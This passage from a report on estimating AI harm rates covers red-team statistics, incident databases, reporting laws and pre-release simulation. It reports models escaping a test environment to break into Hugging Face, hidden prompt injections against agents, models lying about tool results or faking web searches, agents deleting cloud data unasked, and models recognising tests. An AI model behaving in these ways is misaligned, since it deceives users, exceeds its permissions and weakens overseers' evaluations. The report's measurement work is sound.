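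Measured harm rates still depend on the judge, even when the judges are newer models. *X-AgentRed* (2026) describes tests of AI agents in which harm arises from ordinary user requests. With Claude Opus 5 as the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol had a harmful outcome in 46.0% of scenarios and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.4%. With GPT-5.6 as the judge, the rates were 23.6% and 19.6%. Both judges ranked the two models in the same order, but the gap was about 30 percentage points with Claude Opus 5 and 4 with GPT-5.6. Each judge gave the model from its own developer a lower rate than the other judge did, although GPT-5.6 also gave lower rates to two models from other companies.

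### What a clean test rules out

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a developer can conclude when a model passes every test. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research lab of a security company.

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench. If its harm rate on such prompts is 0.1%, the chance of a clean result is 59.4%. If the rate is 0.05%, the chance is 77.1%. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

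[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]^520 = 0.77

A developer who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should therefore still give the higher one a probability of about 44%. Cutting the odds of the higher rate tenfold would take 4,602 clean prompts.

The same test is much more informative about common harms. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts reduces the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. The result also gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the rate for prompts of that kind, whatever the prior odds. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are worthless. But comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding the rate of one. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

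These calculations treat the prompts as independent, but many test sets contain groups of prompts built from the same template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between the results of prompts that share one, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 274 independent prompts.

Success rates are also ambiguous when a test samples several answers per prompt, because they can count prompts or answers. Kaur cites a test of Claude 2 in which Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts (1.2%) had an answer worse than a standard refusal. If one bad answer was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 answers were bad, so the rate per answer was between 0.24% and 1.2%. The rate per answer is closer to a harm rate because users receive answers.

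All these figures are for the test prompts, not deployment traffic. Kaur points out that a test that finds no harm does not by itself put an upper limit on the harm rate in deployment, because all the harm could come from prompts that are common in traffic but almost absent from the test. This is the overlap problem again, and a larger test set of the same kind would not solve it.

Kaur also measured how much test prompts differ from real ones, using AdvBench, HarmBench (another public test set) and 9,089 queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Scored by shared words, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries. When similarity was scored by meaning, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055.

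The gap shows that the test prompts cover a narrower range than ordinary use. Part of the gap probably reflects the variety of ordinary traffic, since two random user queries may also have little in common. Kaur cautions that the user queries represent ordinary use, not deliberate attacks, so the test prompts could still resemble what attackers send.

Skilled red-teamers can learn more from one failed campaign than from thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a team's method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful outputs to provide equally strong evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the team's method instead succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure would provide no evidence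 about whether the model is safe.

The 90% and 10% are illustrative. To replace the 90% with an estimate, a team has to try its method on a model it knows to be unsafe, and Kaur says laboratories almost never report the result. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, because an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer, has not run 100 independent tests.

### How developers describe their test sets

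In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls one test set "representative of challenging examples from production data", which means the conversations are difficult cases, not typical ones. Another set consists of conversations in which users of earlier models flagged factual errors. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in production. It gives similar warnings about its tests for users under 18 and its tests of deception in coding.

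The jailbreak tests also leave out production safeguards such as classifiers, so their results describe the model, not the whole product. OpenAI reports results by number of attempts for attackers who adapt over several turns and for attacks hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Across 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate of these hidden attacks was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison avoids the mismatch that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, because both models faced the same curated attacks and number of attempts. Neither figure measures how often an agent will encounter such an attack.

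The way prompts are chosen can also make a test set favour a new model. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts came from automated attackers instructed to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says those models' lower scores are therefore expected. Suppose 5% of all jailbreaks work on an old model and 5% work on a new one, but the models' weaknesses are unrelated. If a test set contained only jailbreaks that work on the old model, the old model would fail every time and the new one 5% of the time, although they are equally vulnerable.

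OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. This helps show that GPT-6 Astra did not just learn to resist familiar attacks, but the model still had the advantage of facing prompts aimed at its predecessors. Selecting prompts aimed at earlier models may be one reason OpenAI's challenging prompts predicted the direction of real changes in harm barely better than chance.

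### What a single failure proves

Red teaming is much better suited to showing that a failure is possible than to estimating how common it is. One confirmed harmful answer proves that h(x) is above zero for that prompt, even without weights or a representative sample. In Kaur's example with 520 prompts, finding exactly one harmful answer raises the odds of a 0.1% harm rate over a 0.05% rate by a factor of only 1.54. But a developer who had believed that the model could not produce the harm would have to abandon that belief.

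Red-teamers can also find failures that a random sample would almost certainly miss. If a severe harm occurs in one of every 10 million conversations, a developer would have to review about 30 million random conversations for a 95% chance of including one case. A specialist who knows which requests are dangerous can test those requests directly. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming is useful for this and for uncovering kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for. They criticize how those discoveries are then used to compare rates.

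Red-teaming can help fix a weakness even when nobody knows the harm rate. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent assessment of biological risks before OpenAI released the model. With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test. Versions with full production safeguards had refused these requests all along, so the same requests would not have exposed this weakness in one layer of protection in the finished product.

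## Incident reports

A red team knows how many attempts it made, so it can at least calculate a rate for its own prompts. Incident databases and regulators' files provide only a count of the cases that reached them. To turn that count into a harm rate, an analyst has to know how much people used the system and what share of the harmful cases was recorded.

### What an incident count contains

For one kind of harm, the expected count is the product of five numbers:

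count = use × p × P(noticed) × P(reported, if noticed) × P(recorded, if reported)

Here "use" is the number of conversations and p is the harm rate. The product of the last three numbers is the share of harmful conversations that end up in the count. The formula leaves out duplicates and mistaken entries, which raise the count without reflecting additional harm.

Suppose a chatbot becomes both safer and more popular in the course of a year, while journalists start paying more attention to it:

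| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 200 million |
| Harm rate p | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Harmful conversations | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Noticed | 10% | 16% |
| Reported, if noticed | 2% | 2.5% |
| Recorded, if reported | 50% | 50% |
| Incidents in the database | 100 | 200 |

The harm rate halved while the number of recorded incidents doubled. Dividing incidents by use still doesn't show the improvement. The database has one incident per million conversations in both years, because the share of harmful conversations reaching it rose from 0.1% to 0.2%. An analyst who knew only that this share had doubled could work out that the harm rate had halved, but would need the share itself to calculate the rate in either year. Outsiders usually don't know the amount of use either, so the premise of a known domain also fails.

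The share of incidents that reach a database differs between harms. If 90% of deaths but only 0.01% of flattering deceptions are recorded, nine entries of each kind represent 10 deaths and 90,000 deceptions.

Counts of software flaws also depend on how people search for them. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws, and researchers find 50 of them in one year and another 100 in the next, after they start searching with AI tools. The number recorded per year has doubled, although the program has no new flaws.

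The danger may still have changed. Attackers can learn from the published flaws what to target, or use similar tools to find others, while the program's developers can fix the flaws the researchers found. The number of recorded flaws isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue maintained by human editors, began with web searches. According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant took keywords from an existing set of links, searched Google for them, and opened promising results from the first three pages. The assistant left out cases that were hypothetical or had caused no real harm. The editors advise readers to treat the collection as representative of "public incidents", meaning those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover.

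The AI Incident Database held over 750 incidents by 2024, backed by more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). That averages about four reports per incident, so counting reports instead of incidents would give extra weight to the incidents journalists found most interesting. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note the related criticism that reliance on the media limits what people can learn from the database about failures in putting AI systems into practice.

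Reports also arrive late. The AI Incident Database charts the gap between each incident and its first report, and a long gap makes the most recent months look safer than they were.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem to involve neither an incident, where AI led to actual harm, nor a hazard, where it plausibly could. A larger model checks the rest. The models then classify each article, and the event gets the label that most of its articles received. The label can therefore depend on how journalists wrote about the event. For example, if two of three articles on an incident read like accounts of a hazard, the event is labeled a hazard.

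Several of these steps can change the count without any change in harm. The monitor gathers articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A scandal that stays in the news can therefore be counted more than once. Before November 2024 the monitor used older classification methods, and the OECD has been relabelling the earlier cases to make them comparable. The current daily count is also unclear, because the OECD gives both about 10 and about 30 incidents and hazards a day.

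### What developers have to report

Laws that require developers to report incidents can reveal cases that no journalist has heard of, but only cases above a threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), as reproduced by CounselStack, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If they find that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

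Whether developers must report an incident depends largely on whether it has already caused harm. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), developers generally have to report unauthorised access to a model, or loss of control over it, when it leads to injuries or damage.

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-outs within days. One disclosure may well have prompted the others, in which case the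 cluster of reports is weak evidence of when the break-outs happened.

The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly will discover and report fewer incidents without missing any deadlines. The duty to report raises the probability that a noticed incident gets reported but does little to raise the probability that anyone notices it. Because the deadline is short, the first report may rest on early guesses about cause and scale, and the statute allows but does not require developers to amend it.

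In August OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, also argues that California must ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. In November the state published recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), that include expanded incident reporting and independent testing throughout a model's development. If legislators adopt them, reported incidents will probably rise even if models become no more dangerous.

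Californian reports will be hard to turn into rates because they don't have to include how much people used the model. They must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. It must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public, so the published count will depend partly on how many of the public's reports it reviews.

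The EU's AI Act has separate incident reporting rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and the EU has not postponed these reporting duties, according to the National Law Review. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must notify national authorities under Article 73, according to Latham & Watkins. As adopted in 2024, the article gives providers 15 days in general, 10 days after a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

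The European Commission had expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026. In July, however, an EU amendment postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Article 73 will probably yield few reports before those dates. The amendment also sends some serious incident reports to the AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so the number of reports an authority receives may also change because of where they are sent.

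Lawyers and consultants disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable in the EU. Herbosch (2026) says in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was, but that future incidents may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that it was. OpenAI did file a report, so the break-in adds one to a European count of incidents but nothing to the number that California requires developers to report. By late November, the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

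### Checking an expert ranking against incidents

Even without a harm rate, incident counts might show which risks are most common. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a Top 10 of the security risks in applications built on large language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson, who help lead the OWASP project, compared the expert vote behind the 2026 list with a collection of recorded incidents.

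The dataset contains 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 are labelled. About 95% of the labelled incidents (6,297) are records of software flaws from three databases (CVE, GHSA and OSV), and the number of such records depends on how hard people look for flaws. The other 342 come from AIAAIC, a collection of AI harms and controversies that reads like news coverage.

Three language models sorted each incident into one of 20 categories. To find out how often the labels were wrong, a reviewer judged 1,200 incidents by hand, and further hand checks went into the estimates of precision. A category's precision is the share of incidents with that label that belong there, and its recall is the share of incidents belonging there that received the label. In its simplest form, the correction is

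true count = labelled count × precision / recall

If the models put 100 incidents in a category with 13% precision and 50% recall, only 13 of them belong there, and those 13 are half of the true total of 26. Lambros and Wilson extend this calculation with a negative-binomial model, which allows counts to vary more than independent random events would and carries the uncertainty about precision and recall into the ranking. Low precision by itself lowers the estimate and only low recall raises it, although they write at one point that low precision leads to large upward corrections.

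Precision ranged from 93% for two categories, including prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions that hijack a model), to 13% for weaknesses in the stores of embeddings that applications search. All the separate hand checks of precision came from the databases of software flaws. For the AIAAIC cases, the model's assumed precision is centred on 50%, and its assumed recall is about 1% in 16 of the 20 categories. At their average values, these assumptions would turn 10 labelled news stories into about 500 true ones, more than the 342 AIAAIC cases in the whole collection. The fitted model averages over a wide range of values, but much of the correction for AIAAIC cases still comes from the assumptions.

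In three categories almost all incidents come from only one of the two kinds of source, so the model can't check one kind against the other:

- data and model poisoning, which is tampering with what a model learns from
- vector and embedding weaknesses
- unbounded consumption, where an application lets users run up excessive computing costs.

The blended ranking places these three using only the vote of about 29 expert practitioners. For the rest, the vote counts for three quarters and the incidents for one quarter.

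The experts and the incidents agreed only weakly. Over the 17 categories that allowed a comparison, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.20 out of a possible 1, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. (This measure is Cohen's kappa, which is unrelated to the flag ratio κ.) Some of the differences were large:

| Risk | Expert rank | Incident rank | 90% interval for incident rank |
|---|---|---|---|
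| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 | 4 to 18 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 16 | 6 to 20 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| Weaponized LLM abuse | 17 | 8 | 3 to 15 |

Memory poisoning, which plants false information in the memory an AI agent keeps between sessions, is so new that few public cases exist. The categories of misinformation and weaponized abuse overlap, since a political deepfake could belong to either. Disclosure of sensitive information was near the top in both rankings.

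Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking robust because replacing the classifier did not change the order. Four language models relabelled the evaluation set, but three had already taken part in the original sorting, so only Mistral Large was new. The best of the four scored 0.744 for balanced accuracy, which gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. The original classifier scored 0.863, and its ordering of the categories correlated at 0.918 with the ordering from the hand labels. This is some evidence that the incident ranking doesn't depend on the choice of classifier, although one new model is a narrow test and all four date from 2024 or 2025. It isn't evidence that the experts are right, because their vote never depended on a classifier. Prompt injection stayed at the top of the blended list mainly because the expert vote has three quarters of the weight.

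The hand labels are also less reliable than the correlation suggests. One person made all 1,200 final decisions and overruled the models' consensus in 553 of them. When the researchers classified a separate set of 46 incidents involving AI agents, they reproduced only 26% of the curators' labels.

### Misfiled and missing incidents

The correction covers only incidents already in the collection, although Lambros and Wilson describe the corrected figure as the true rate at which incidents occur. If two risks each cause 1,000 incidents, and public databases receive half of the first kind and a twentieth of the second, a flawless classifier would count 500 and 50. Its precision and recall would both be 100%, so the correction would change nothing, and the ranking would show a tenfold difference between two risks that cause the same number of incidents.

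Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks low among incidents because developers actively defend against it, so fewer attacks succeed. But companies may also fix successful attacks without publishing them, in which case prompt injection would also rank low. They acknowledge that their sources miss unreported incidents.

### Estimating the unseen from two lists

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many cases are missing. Ecologists devised it to count animals. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Two incident lists can serve as the two catches.

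Suppose 1,000 incidents occur. List A contains 200 of them, list B contains 100, and 20 are on both. List A therefore has 20% of the incidents on list B. If A is equally good at finding the incidents that B missed, its 200 entries are 20% of the total:

estimated total = 200 × 100 / 20 = 1,000

The lists together contain 280 incidents, so the method estimates that 720 more went unlisted. The proof by Adams and colleagues about two error-prone reports uses the same logic and the same assumption, that the reports are independent given the truth.

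Incident lists that draw on news coverage violate this condition. Suppose the press covers 200 of the 1,000 incidents. List A includes 80% of the covered incidents and 5% of the rest. List B includes 40% and 2.5%, respectively.

| | Press coverage | No press coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| On list A | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| On list B | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| On both lists | 64 | 1 | 65 |

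The lists still contain 200 and 100 incidents, but their overlap has grown from 20 to 65, so the estimated total falls to 200 × 100 / 65, or about 308. The analyst would believe that the lists had missed about 73 incidents when they had missed 765.

The size of this error has a simple form. Let a and b be an incident's chances of getting onto each list, which vary from one incident to the next. In a large population,

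estimated total / true total ≈ mean(a) × mean(b) / [mean(a) × mean(b) + cov(a, b)]

In the example, the means are 0.2 and 0.1 and the covariance is 0.045, so the ratio is 0.02 / 0.065, or 31%. Whenever the same features make an incident likely to appear on both lists, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low, so it is at best a lower bound.

An analyst who knows which incidents had press coverage can estimate each group separately. The estimates are correct, at 160 × 80 / 64 = 200 for the covered incidents and 40 × 20 / 1 = 800 for the others. But the 800 depends on a single incident that appears on both lists. With two such incidents the estimate would be 400, and with none there would be no estimate. If both lists took cases only from the news, as the OECD's monitor does, the method would estimate the 200 covered incidents correctly but could not estimate the rest.

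A third list is of limited help. Three lists give seven counts, one for each combination of lists an incident can appear on. If the analyst can't tell which incidents had press coverage, that is too few to estimate all eight unknowns in the example: the total, the share with coverage, and each list's inclusion rates for incidents with and without coverage. Adding another news-based database, however large, doesn't solve this.

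The estimate can also be too high. This happens when the overlap is too small, either because editors skip cases that another database already has or because an analyst fails to recognise that two entries describe the same event. In the independent example, finding 10 matches instead of 20 would double the estimated total to 2,000.

Matching records between lists is also difficult. Lambros and Wilson published their labels under internal identifiers, so outsiders can't link the records directly to the source databases. California's yearly summaries will be anonymised, so their incidents will be hard to find in a news-based list. The Office of Emergency Services could make the comparison itself, since it receives reports from both developers and the public through its portal. Those two lists might depend on each other less than two sets of news stories do, unless members of the public mostly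 report what they have read about. The result would still be a count of incidents above the legal threshold, and the office would need developers' usage figures to turn it into a rate.

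## Sampling designs that recover a harm rate

Incident counts depend on unknown reporting rates. A developer with complete logs can avoid this problem by drawing conversations for review at random, because the developer then sets each conversation's probability of selection and doesn't have to estimate it.

### Weighting by known probabilities

Write πᵢ for the probability that reviewers read conversation i, and yᵢ for their verdict, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The estimated harm rate is

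p̂ = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

where N is the number of conversations in the population and the sum runs over the ones that reviewers read. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this estimator in 1952, and it bears their names. A harmful conversation with a 1-in-200 chance of review counts as 200 if reviewers read it and as nothing if they don't. On average it counts as exactly 1, so the whole estimate is right on average.

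This argument requires no latent field, Poisson process or assumption about why people flag conversations. The developer only has to know the probabilities of review and give every harmful conversation some chance of being reviewed. Zidek and colleagues used the same kind of weight for British smoke monitors, but they had to estimate each site's probability of staying open. Any error in those estimates carried over into the result.

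Selection probabilities can depend on flags, as in two-phase sampling. The developer first records easily collected information about every conversation, such as whether a user flagged it. Reviewers then read a random sample, drawn with probabilities that depend on that information. The developer can thus use flags to help decide which conversations reviewers read without biasing the estimate.

### Auditing the million conversations

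In the running example, reviewers have already read all 5,195 flagged conversations and confirmed 200 as harmful. Suppose they now read a random audit sample of 5,000 of the 994,805 unflagged conversations. Each unflagged conversation has a 0.5% chance of selection, so each harmful one they find counts as 199. The unflagged traffic contains 800 harmful conversations, and the reviewers should expect to find about 4. If they find exactly 4, the estimate is

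(200 + 4 × 199) / 1,000,000 = 0.0996%

The true rate is 0.1%, but an estimate based on four conversations is imprecise. An exact 95% binomial interval puts the number of harmful unflagged conversations between about 217 and 2,037. Adding the 200 confirmed flags gives a harm rate between 0.04% and 0.22%. The flags alone were compatible with any rate from 0.02% to 99.5%. The 5,000 reviews remove nearly all of that range, including the 3.9% obtained by dividing confirmed cases by flags.

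Reading every flagged conversation does little to improve this estimate. The audit's typical error is about 400 harmful conversations, on a true total of 1,000. If the reviewers had ignored the flags and read the same number of conversations (10,195) at random from the whole million, the typical error would have been about 310. The most precise split of those reviews is about 350 flagged conversations and 9,850 others, which gives a typical error of about 290. Developers have other reasons to read flagged conversations, since they find most of the cases they can fix there, but someone who wants only the harm rate would do better to read mostly unflagged ones.

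False alarms can also more than double the estimate. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless conversation in 1,000 as harmful, they will report about 9 harmful conversations instead of 4. A second reviewer can check those nine quickly. Finding harmful conversations that the first reviewer missed takes much longer, because somebody has to reread the other 4,991.

### Adding a classifier

A developer can make the first phase more informative by running a classifier on every unflagged conversation. Suppose 560 of the 800 missed harmful conversations get scores in the top 1%. That group contains 9,948 conversations, 5.6% of them harmful. The other 984,857 include the remaining 240 harmful conversations, a rate of about one in 4,100.

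The table shows the typical error for different allocations of the 5,000 reviews. Errors are measured in numbers of harmful conversations, and the total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of its two parts.

| Reviews in the top 1% | Reviews in the rest | Error from the top 1% | Error from the rest | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 28 | 486 | 487 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 40 | 307 | 310 |
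| 1,000 | 4,000 | 69 | 243 | 252 |
| 650 | 4,350 | 87 | 233 | 248 |

Without the classifier the total error was about 400, so a team that sends four fifths of its reviews to the most suspicious conversations does worse than a team with no classifier. The last row is close to the best possible allocation. It follows a rule due to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, under which the number of reviews in each group is proportional to

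N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the size of the group and p its harm rate. The rest of the traffic has a far lower harm rate than the top 1%, but it is about 100 times as large, so it gets 87% of the reviews.

Even with the best allocation, the harm that the classifier misses accounts for 88% of the squared error. Reviewers should expect to find only one harmful conversation outside the top 1%, which the estimate counts as 226, and there is a 35% chance that they find none. Finding none would still be consistent with up to about 680 harmful conversations there. Reading the entire top 1% as well would only reduce the typical error from 248 to 233.

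Using all 5,000 reviews on the top 1% of conversations would consistently give an estimate of about 760 harmful conversations, give or take 23, but it would always omit the other 240.

A better classifier helps more than extra reviews of what the current one already finds. If it placed 720 of the 800 in the top 1%, the best allocation would have a typical error of about 160. But a classifier trained on flagged conversations may detect the harms users already report and miss the rest. The weighted estimate would still be right on average, however accurate the classifier is, but its typical error would be larger than the developer expected.

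### What the audit reveals about κ

The audit can also be used to estimate the flag ratio, κ. Users flagged 200 of an estimated 996 harmful conversations (20%) and 0.5% of the harmless ones, so κ is about 40. The audit's interval for the harm rate corresponds to a κ between 18 and 96. Like Galicia's second survey, the audit provides information that a larger preferential sample could not, with the advantage that it covers the same period as the flags.

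Once an audit has estimated κ, the developer can use flagged outputs to estimate the harm rate between audits. Suppose that 150 of the next month's flagged outputs are harmful and 5,000 are harmless. The odds of harm among them are 0.03, and dividing by the κ of 40 gives a harm rate of about 0.075%. This figure is as uncertain as the audit's κ. The change from the first month is much more certain, because κ cancels when one month's odds are divided by the other's. The odds fell by 25%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 40%.

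All of this requires κ to have stayed the same, which happens only if users flag each kind of harm as often as before and the mix of harms has not changed. A new feedback button, a new group of users or a different definition of harm can change how often users flag each kind. A patch can change the mix, as it did when the developer removed only the obvious harms, which lowered κ from 40 to 8.

A repeat audit might not detect that fall in κ. After the patch, 5,000 random unflagged conversations would contain 2.4 harmful ones on average, compared with 0.4 if κ were still 40. Finding three or more would be strong evidence against the old value, because it would happen less than 1% of the time if κ were unchanged. But reviewers would find that many in only 43% of audits after the patch, so finding fewer than three in an audit of this size is weak evidence that the old κ still applies.

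### Simulating a deployment before release

An audit measures a model that people already use, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a harm rate in advance. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI estimate one using conversations with the new model's predecessor. They pick users' messages at random, delete everything after each chosen message, and have the new model write the next answer. Every eligible message has the same chance of selection, so they don't need to weight the results, although a long conversation is more likely to enter the sample than a short one.

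An automated audit searches the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Graders based on GPT-5 Thinking then check each answer for 20 known kinds, which include disallowed content and misaligned actions such as lying about a tool's results. The forecast rate for each problem is the share of answers that have it. After the release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, so anyone with access to the data can check the forecast.

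Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations with four models. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, from two weeks in March 2026, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, and only those for GPT-5.4 were blind. The team registered a first version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

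#### Predicting the direction of change

When the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions from the simulation were correct for 12 of 13 changes (92%), and predictions from challenging prompts were correct for 7 (54%). Across all 27 changes, including the small ones, the simulation had 20 correct predictions and challenging prompts had 16.

Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where the prompts produced no failures from any model and so predicted no change. When the prompts did predict a change, they got its direction right 7 times out of 10, compared with 9 out of 10 for the simulation on the same changes. This evidence suggests the selected prompts are slightly more informative than the 54% figure implies. Part of their weakness is that a test set with no failures can't detect an increase from one very low rate to another.

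#### Predicting the rate itself

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, as cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
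|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was a clear success, because the rate tripled and the simulation predicted almost all of the increase. Overall, though, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4's rates would stay the same, which a developer could have done without running a simulation. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score, which measured how probable each forecast made the actual counts, was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that the simulation was better).

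The simulation forecast better than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. OpenAI stresses the large changes because they matter most for release decisions. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, and assuming no change necessarily gives a bad forecast when they change a lot. The split shows where the simulation is useful, but not that it forecasts better overall.

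The comparison also depended on a single number, GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts. The registered version gave this rate as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. The simulation had the better average score until the error was corrected, when the assumption of no change moved ahead, although neither difference was statistically significant. The simulation did better than rates estimated from challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat that result as confirmatory, because they had corrected an error in the estimates after seeing the outcomes.

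The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about 3. But calculator hacking is also the simulation's main success at discovering new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit of a simulated deployment would have found it before that model's release. This was the only significant new misalignment known from the period, so we can't infer much from it about how many others the audit would catch.

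To find the cause of their errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own users in a simulated environment. Since what users asked hadn't changed, any gap between those answers and the real ones had to come from the environment. The environment caused most of the large errors, and with a perfect one, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that their software generated answers differently from the live product, and they have since changed that software. Uniform sampling had largely solved the problem of which conversations to examine, but it couldn't ensure that the model behaved in the simulation as it does in use.

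Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the simulation on public data. When Williams and colleagues used public WildChat conversations instead of recent ChatGPT traffic, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Using the simulation to pick the better of two models then worked 63.9% of the time, which is above chance but well below the rate with private data.

### Whether a model recognises the test

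A model that realises it is in a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use, which would make the test's harm rate too low. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was a test, searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and searched the same reasoning for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how it will be graded or overseen.

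| Measure | Real traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy judges it a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

All three rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic. The separate copy classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, a slightly smaller share than for real ones. It identified traditional tests mostly by features of their format, such as exam-style questions, that rarely appear in conversations with real users.

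Later models complicate this result. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI describes simulating 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. If the flags were independent, the 95% interval for the reduction would be about 30% to 69%. But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

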